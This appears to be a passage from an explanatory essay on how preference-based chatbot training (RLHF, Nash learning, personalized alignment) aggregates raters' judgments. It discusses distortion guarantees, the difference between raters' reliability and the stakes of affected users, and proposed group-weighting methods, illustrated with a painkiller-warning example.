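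Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard RLHF grows at least as fast as β, which is about twice the minimum in the table when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average.

The gap can become much larger because developers also limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behavior. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and β is 10. Almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values only B. The original chatbot hardly ever gives answer C, and training can't change that, so the choice is between A and B. If C appears in comparisons at least 25,000 times as often as A or B, almost all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C, which both usually lose. B wins slightly more often than A because of its few supporters.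 Standard training therefore prefers B, although A provides 500 times the average benefit. This example is contrived and follows a construction by Gölz and colleagues, but it shows that which answers developers compare can matter as much as how they count the choices.

A chatbot can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers, which a town can't do with a flood barrier. If half the users want only A and half want only B, a single policy satisfies half of them on average, while a personalized one can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to every group on a prepared list, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer and the chatbot is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

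Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mixture. Coffee is an easy case because one customer's order doesn't affect anyone else. Personalized answers would not settle a dispute about whether a chatbot should help someone write a message that harasses a third person.

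All these guarantees assume that everyone has the same β. If people differ in β, even unlimited comparisons from each person reveal only the product βs, so a method that maximizes total estimated value will favor people who answer more consistently, as if they had more at stake.

### When the raters are not the people affected

Paid raters usually have no stake in the answers they compare. They may never use the chatbot, and their pay doesn't depend on whether its users get good advice. If s in the logistic model meant the rater's own interest, it would be close to 0 and they would choose nearly at random. In practice they often choose consistently because they follow instructions or care about doing the job well. The s that a developer estimates from their choices may therefore reflect how clear a difference looks to them, and it can be low on an important question if the raters are bored.

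In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons to use raters' judgments. Raters may extend the developers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or community standards, or have authority as representatives of the public. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, took the first view when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They tended to reject prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

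Coyne's distinction helps show which weights make sense. If raters stand in for the developers, competence means predicting what the developers would choose, and if they provide evidence about a fact, it means being right about that fact. There is no reason in either case to give a rater more votes for having more at stake.

When raters represent other people, as delegates in a council do, the stakes that matter are those of the people represented. Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about a common painkiller either briefly or with a long warning. Of every 1,000 users, 900 are healthy and each gain 1 unit from the brief answer, while 100 have kidney disease and each gain 20 units from the warning. A representative panel of ten raters, one with kidney disease, would probably prefer the brief answer by 9 to 1, even though the warning produces a larger total gain (2,000 units compared with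 900).

If the rater with kidney disease is right about the patients' interests 90% of the time, that rater's choice indicates an expected gain of (0.9 − 0.1) × 2,000, or 1,600 units. That choice should outweigh those of the other nine raters even if they are certain to be right about healthy users. The rater's personal stake doesn't enter the calculation. A nurse who judged the patients' interests equally well should have the same weight, though a developer may reasonably doubt that many people without the disease would judge them that well.

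Coyne cites the view that people in a given situation are often the only ones who can anticipate how a decision will harm them. If so, the people with most at stake are also the most competent raters, unlike the residents in the flood barrier example. Coyne recommends separate training procedures for different kinds of question. Experts might judge medication doses, for example, while a representative group judges whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. This resembles asking engineers how a barrier performs and residents what they value. But a representative group gives people influence according to their numbers, which isn't enough to protect the patients here. Coyne allows that group membership might justify extra weight.

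### Methods that give groups different weights

Coyne describes a 2022 method called jury learning, which models each rater individually and lets the developer choose which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportions. A developer could set those proportions according to who is affected, but the method doesn't calculate them.

Other methods avoid comparing stakes. An appendix to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method that represents each stakeholder's values as a vector, scales every vector to length 1, and averages the results. Someone with values of 3 and 4 on two criteria then has the same influence as someone with values of 0.3 and 0.4, because both vectors become 0.6 and 0.8. This is reasonable when doctors and patients are discussing transplant priorities, since nobody can gain influence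 by exaggerating, but it treats everyone's overall stake as equal.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) examines a method in which a language model gives each stakeholder a weight and a satisfaction score, then adds up the products. The weights should stay the same across answers to the same request, but they drift. With two stakeholders, the drift changed an answer's score by an average of 2.6% of the typical spread between answers; with eight, it was 14.4%. Using such weights as stakes would be risky, since an answer could score higher only because the model weighted the stakeholders differently.

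The closest proposal to a hybrid rule comes from outside preference training. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose rating the severity of AI incidents and weighting stakeholder groups by both expertise and impact. If a serious conflict can't be resolved, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities prevails. They have not yet tested the scheme on real incidents. Any version that simply added expertise to impact would combine quantities with different units, as adding stakes to log-odds does.

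None of these methods trains a reward model with weights for both the raters' reliability and the stakes of the people affected, and no other published method appears to. A developer could do this by following the same steps as in the tariff vote, using questions with known answers to measure how well raters judge each group's interests, and separate evidence about users to weight the groups.

To weight the groups, the developer would have to state how much more a warning matters to a user with kidney disease than a shorter answer matters to a healthy user. Counting every rater equally is also a judgment about this, because with nine healthy users for every patient, it leads to the better answer only if a patient has less than nine times as much at stake.
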